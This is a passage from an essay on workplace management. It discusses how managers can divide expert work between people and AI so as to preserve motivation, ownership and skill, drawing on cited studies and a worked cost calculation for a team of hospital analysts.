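That is a good reason to ask about tasks instead of job titles, but workers' answers are a poor guide to what is safe to automate. The survey collected 620 ratings, fewer than four per task, and asked what workers believed AI could do without testing whether it could. Preparing and reviewing legal documents was among the tasks that felt pointless, and mistakes there can be expensive. Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can feel meaningless and still matter for compliance or accountability. If a task serves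 no purpose, it is better to drop it than to automate it.

The analyst's manager could sort tasks by whether the analyst prizes them and whether AI does them well. These examples are again invented.

| | AI does it well | AI does it badly |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst prizes it | Finding the cause of a delay: divide it into stages | Persuading a hospital to change its booking system: leave it with her |
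| She would gladly lose it | Formatting tables: hand it over | Getting permission to use patient data: simplify it or share it out |

Giving AI the easy work also changes the work left for staff. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, in which 40 sales agents served 3,144 customers with or without help from a chatbot. The chatbot took over routine work and filtered out uninterested customers, which left the agents with harder conversations. The more skilled agents reported more motivation, freedom and satisfaction, while the less skilled ones reported stress and lower morale.

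Experts may react more like the skilled agents, but they may still want some simple tasks during the day. Ghosh and colleagues mention a study of customer service staff who found their work more meaningful after automation left them more time for emotional support. The remaining work felt heavy, though, and they missed the simple "take-a-breather" tasks. An analyst may likewise welcome twenty minutes of formatting tables after a difficult meeting.

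### When AI is best at the task people prize

AI can often do the tasks that people enjoy, so giving AI the work it does well will sometimes conflict with leaving experts the work they like. Suppose the model is now better than the analyst at finding the cause of a delay, which is the part of the job she loves. Her manager can first check whether the task has stages, since AI may be more useful in some than in others.

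*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short stories. Each story went through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. In one group people did everything, in another AI did everything, and in each of the other four people did one kind of stage and AI did the rest. In all, 333 people contributed to 427 stories, and separate judges rated their creativity.

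Stories made entirely by AI got higher creativity ratings than those made entirely by people (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7), but the AI stories resembled each other much more. Human planning made the stories more varied without a detectable loss of creativity, and most of that variety remained after AI revised them. Human reviewing added almost no variety, and people enjoyed it less than writing. Letting the analyst decide what to investigate might therefore benefit her department as well as make her happier.

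The support for this is indirect. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old. Variety is also worth more in fiction than in a hospital report, where ten analysts should ideally find the same cause. Li and colleagues didn't find that people enjoyed planning more than the other stages. They argued for it because it did reasonably well on every measure.

If AI is better even at choosing the question, the analyst can still work on the problem before she sees the model's answer. Her attempt is useful as a check on the model, not just as a way to keep her engaged. Suppose the model gets the cause of a delay wrong in 10% of reports and she gets it wrong in 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2%. Their mistakes may well be related, though, because both use the same data, and someone still has to find out which answer is right when they disagree.

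Sometimes that check isn't worth the delay. If software detects tumours faster and more accurately alone than with a specialist's help, a hospital shouldn't make patients wait just to preserve work the specialist enjoys. The manager then has to look for other work that the specialist could care about.

### Choice, consultation and job crafting

Self-determination theory predicts that people will mind AI less if they decide when to use it. When Ghosh and colleagues interviewed workers about the future, seven of eight IT workers expected to keep or gain autonomy, since they would adapt the AI to their own needs. Four of the eight healthcare workers expected to lose some, because AI would make decisions for them. These were guesses, and experiments that randomly assign which experts can choose when to use AI would be far better evidence.

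Experts who are free to choose when to use AI may also come to rely on it too much without noticing at the time. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when asking had less of a downside. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone. This may be because weaker puzzle solvers asked more, but an analyst with a tight deadline could easily choose the quick answer every day and regret it after a year. She also shouldn't be able to opt out of a second check by software if it catches dangerous errors.

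Experts can have a say before the department buys anything. SmarterArticles' *Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) argues that workers should have a binding say in what gets automated. One of its better reasons is that AI developers seem to misjudge what users want. The 202 workers in the survey preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while the 197 developers said they would design polite, strict and imaginative ones.

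That is a reason for managers to ask, but it isn't evidence that asking keeps anyone motivated. It plausibly does, as long as the answers can still change the decision. If the contract is already signed, consulting people may only make them more cynical.

Giving analysts a binding say is harder to justify when other people depend on the work, because the analysts' interest in keeping investigations they enjoy can conflict with patients' interest in shorter waits. A reasonable compromise is to have the department decide how fast and accurate the reports must be and let the analysts decide how to divide the work within those limits.

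In job crafting, employees go further and reshape their own jobs without waiting for a manager. Many already do this with AI. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (Law and Varanasi, 2025) reviewed 23 studies covering 18 occupations. One fact-checker, for example, had ChatGPT summarise the top 200 headlines and email the result every six hours, which replaced a laborious search for trending topics.

The same review found that people took on new work supervising the AI, and that splitting tasks between people and software left some jobs fragmented. It also found that some people bypassed colleagues and subordinates they would once have asked. So an analyst who redesigns her job alone may unintentionally take interesting work away from a junior.

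The evidence for job crafting training is better than for most practices here, but most of it comes from jobs where AI wasn't the issue. Across 14 studies, the training raised engagement by about 0.3 standard deviations. The chapter *Job Crafting Interventions* calls it promising for well-being and somewhat less so for performance. *Effect of Job Crafting Intervention Program on Harmonious Work Passion* reports a randomised trial in which workshops increased nurses' passion for their work but not their commitment to their careers, so a workshop may not do much to help managers prevent resignations. *Job Crafting Revisited* (2026) warns that job crafting can add to people's workload and lead to burnout, which seems likely if they take on interesting tasks without giving up dull ones.

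### Who drafts first

Experts can keep a stronger sense of ownership over a task by starting it themselves. Zwingmann and colleagues found that people who wrote a draft before using AI felt much more ownership than people who began with an AI draft. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) suggests that ownership can affect what people do afterwards. AI wrote better personal goals than people wrote for themselves, but people were less likely to act on goals they hadn't written, with a 26% gap in follow-through. Follow-through fell most among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who are also the most likely to want help.

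A person's commitment matters more for a personal goal than for a hospital report. The closest thing to a personal goal at work may be a development plan or a research agenda, so the analyst should probably write her own plans for the year, even if AI would phrase them better.

An expert who is stuck can ask the AI for questions instead of a draft. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports two experiments in which people felt more ownership of their ideas when the AI asked them questions than when it led the process. The analyst could have the AI question her about the waiting times before it suggests an explanation.

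Not all published advice fits these findings. In a 2025 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Liu, Wu and colleagues, whose experiments found that people were bored on the task after using AI, gave managers five recommendations:

- Use AI's output as a starting point for people to develop.
- Follow AI-assisted tasks with engaging work that people do alone.
- Explain clearly how AI assists people without replacing them.
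- Alternate between the two kinds of work, starting the day with demanding solo tasks.
- Train staff to use AI thoughtfully.

The experiments didn't test any of these as a management practice. Using AI's output as a starting point may save time but reduce motivation, since Zwingmann and colleagues' participants felt less ownership when they worked this way. Engaging solo work might reduce boredom, but the second task in the experiments was an ordinary office task, so the results don't show whether a more engaging one would have helped. Starting the day with solo work avoids the sequence that people found boring, but it may not solve the problem, because according to Gülen, motivation also fell when people worked alone first and then used AI. Clear explanations and training are sensible, but their effect on motivation is unknown.

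### Practice for juniors and time to teach them

A senior analyst who hands over an investigation already knows how to do one. A junior who never does one may not learn, and may later sign off drafts she can't judge. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several trials that measured what people could do after using AI:

- Shen and Tamkin had software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster.
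- Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among 211 people. Access to an assistant raised scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
- In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved performance at first but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people worked alone.

How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Those who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who asked for finished text or solutions. The participants chose how to use it, though, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations. Still, a rule that juniors try a problem first and then ask for hints or explanations is easy to adopt, and it fits the results better than a complete ban.

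Experienced people may need practice too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists who had begun using AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the drop is a reason for hospitals to schedule some work without AI.

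Practicing with less AI may help motivation as well as skill. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites a 2024 study, *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, which, according to its title, found better motivation, engagement and skill when AI automated only part of the work during training.

Juniors also need someone to tell them where they went wrong, and AI may not free up time for this. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Liu and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a field experiment with 11 teaching assistants on a university machine-learning course. The assistants received editable AI drafts of feedback for randomly chosen pieces of work. The drafts made it easier to start but didn't do the job for them, so the assistants gave feedback more often when they had a draft and spent more time on feedback in total.

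If mentoring works the same way, a manager should schedule it in advance instead of hoping that AI will free up time. Mentoring might also help the senior analyst feel needed when colleagues ask her fewer questions, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Wider responsibilities

Managers could also give experts new responsibilities to replace the tasks they lose. The analyst could present her findings at the hospital, help change the booking system and come back in six months to see whether patients wait less. That would raise task identity, because she would follow the problem to its solution, and feedback, because she would learn whether she was right.

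Field experiments support bringing workers closer to the people they help. Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012) review several in which telephone fundraisers met or learned about people who benefited from their work. In one, new fundraisers got about twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group. Fundraisers have a dull job with an easily counted result, so a senior doctor, who already meets her patients every day, has less to gain. Analysts and engineers probably have more to gain than doctors because they may never meet anyone who uses their work.

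Wider responsibilities have to replace some of an expert's existing work. If the analyst still has to approve as many drafts as before, hospital visits will take up her evenings. Some experts also chose their profession because they prefer solving problems to attending meetings, and the new job could be worse for them than the old one.

### The case against keeping tasks human

The most obvious objection to all this is that it reduces output. *Work Redesign* gives the traditional argument that simple, specialised, repetitive jobs can be more efficient, easier to staff and cheaper in training and pay. It also argues that employers can often improve efficiency and satisfaction together. But if a model needs an hour for an investigation that takes the analyst three weeks, no way of arranging the work will make the analyst as fast, and the delay will harm patients as well as the department.

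Protecting a task may also only delay the adjustment. An analyst who spends three more years on investigations that AI does better loses time she could have used to learn other work, and she will be older when she has to learn it.

Finally, the protected task can feel like make-work. If the analyst knows that her manager already has the model's answer and is letting her look for it just to keep her happy, her situation is similar to that of the students who watched their Lego figures being taken apart. Danaher and Nyholm's point that needless difficulty doesn't add to an achievement also applies here. Reserving a task for a person is easier to defend when their work changes the result, provides a check or builds a skill that someone will need.

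Some employers will still want to protect tasks to keep their staff, and simple arithmetic shows when that pays. Suppose a department lets each of ten analysts do part of her work without AI, which takes two hours a week longer than it would with AI. Over 45 weeks, the team spends 900 extra hours. At $60 an hour, including overheads, that costs $54,000 a year. If it costs $90,000 to replace an analyst, counting recruitment and the months before the newcomer is fully useful, then

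resignations the policy must prevent each year = 54,000 ÷ 90,000 = 0.6

For the policy to pay for itself through retention in a team of ten, the resignation rate would have to fall by six percentage points, for example from 15% to 9%. If only 5% resign in a normal year, even preventing every resignation wouldn't be enough.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Resignations to prevent each year |
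|---|---|---|
| None | $54,000 | 0.60 |
| Only the four analysts who want it take part | $21,600 | 0.24 |
| The work also produces findings worth $30,000 that AI would have missed | $24,000 | 0.27 |
| AI improves, so the extra time rises to five hours a week | $135,000 | 1.50 |

Six percentage points is a lot to expect. In the Gallup panel, even the fear of losing one's job to technology was associated with only a 4.1-point rise in the share of people actively looking for another one, and many who look won't leave. Retention alone therefore rarely justifies protecting a task for everyone. The case is much stronger if the manager protects the task only for those who care about it, or if the work is useful in itself. She should also repeat the calculation as AI improves, because the extra time is likely to grow.

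### A sequence for one team

Most research on job redesign is about individuals. Edelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on how teams redesign their own work and found that 90 of the 12,946 studies they screened met their criteria. The following sequence for the ten analysts combines the better-supported practices, but it has not been tested as a whole.

1. Each analyst lists last month's tasks and rates how pointless each one feels, how much she would like AI to do it and how sorry she would be to lose it. Ghia and colleagues' five statements are a reasonable measure of pointlessness. The question about being sorry is untested. The analysts should answer separately, so that the loudest person doesn't decide what everyone enjoys.
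2. The manager drops tasks that serve no purpose and hands over the unpopular ones that AI does reliably, after checking a sample of its work. Workers say they want this, but its effect on whether they stay is untested.
3. For prized tasks that AI does well, the analyst frames the problem and makes the final decision. She writes two or three sentences about her approach before she opens the AI. Short experiments support starting without AI, but *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* lists as an open question whether so brief a description is related to people's autonomy and satisfaction.
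4. The team turns off unprompted suggestions, and each analyst may vary the arrangement unless accuracy requires a common rule. The support for this is one small experiment with imagined jobs, so it is untested in a real team.
5. The manager puts juniors' first attempts and time for mentoring into the calendar before she sets deadlines. Experiments give some support to trying first and asking for hints. The right number of hours is unknown.
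6. After three months and again after six, the analysts repeat their ratings, and the manager compares errors and hours with the earlier figures. Juniors also do a short piece of work without AI. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* suggests some signs of success, such as staff saying that AI mostly removes "grunt work" and that their confidence in their main skills is steady or rising. These signs are proposals that nobody has yet shown to predict who stays.

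Ten people are too few for a small change in the average to mean much, so the manager should also ask each analyst what has become better or worse. If half the team starts three months later, she also gets a rough comparison. If the analysts don't care about the protected work, and it isn't building skills or catching errors, she can stop spending 900 hours a year on it.
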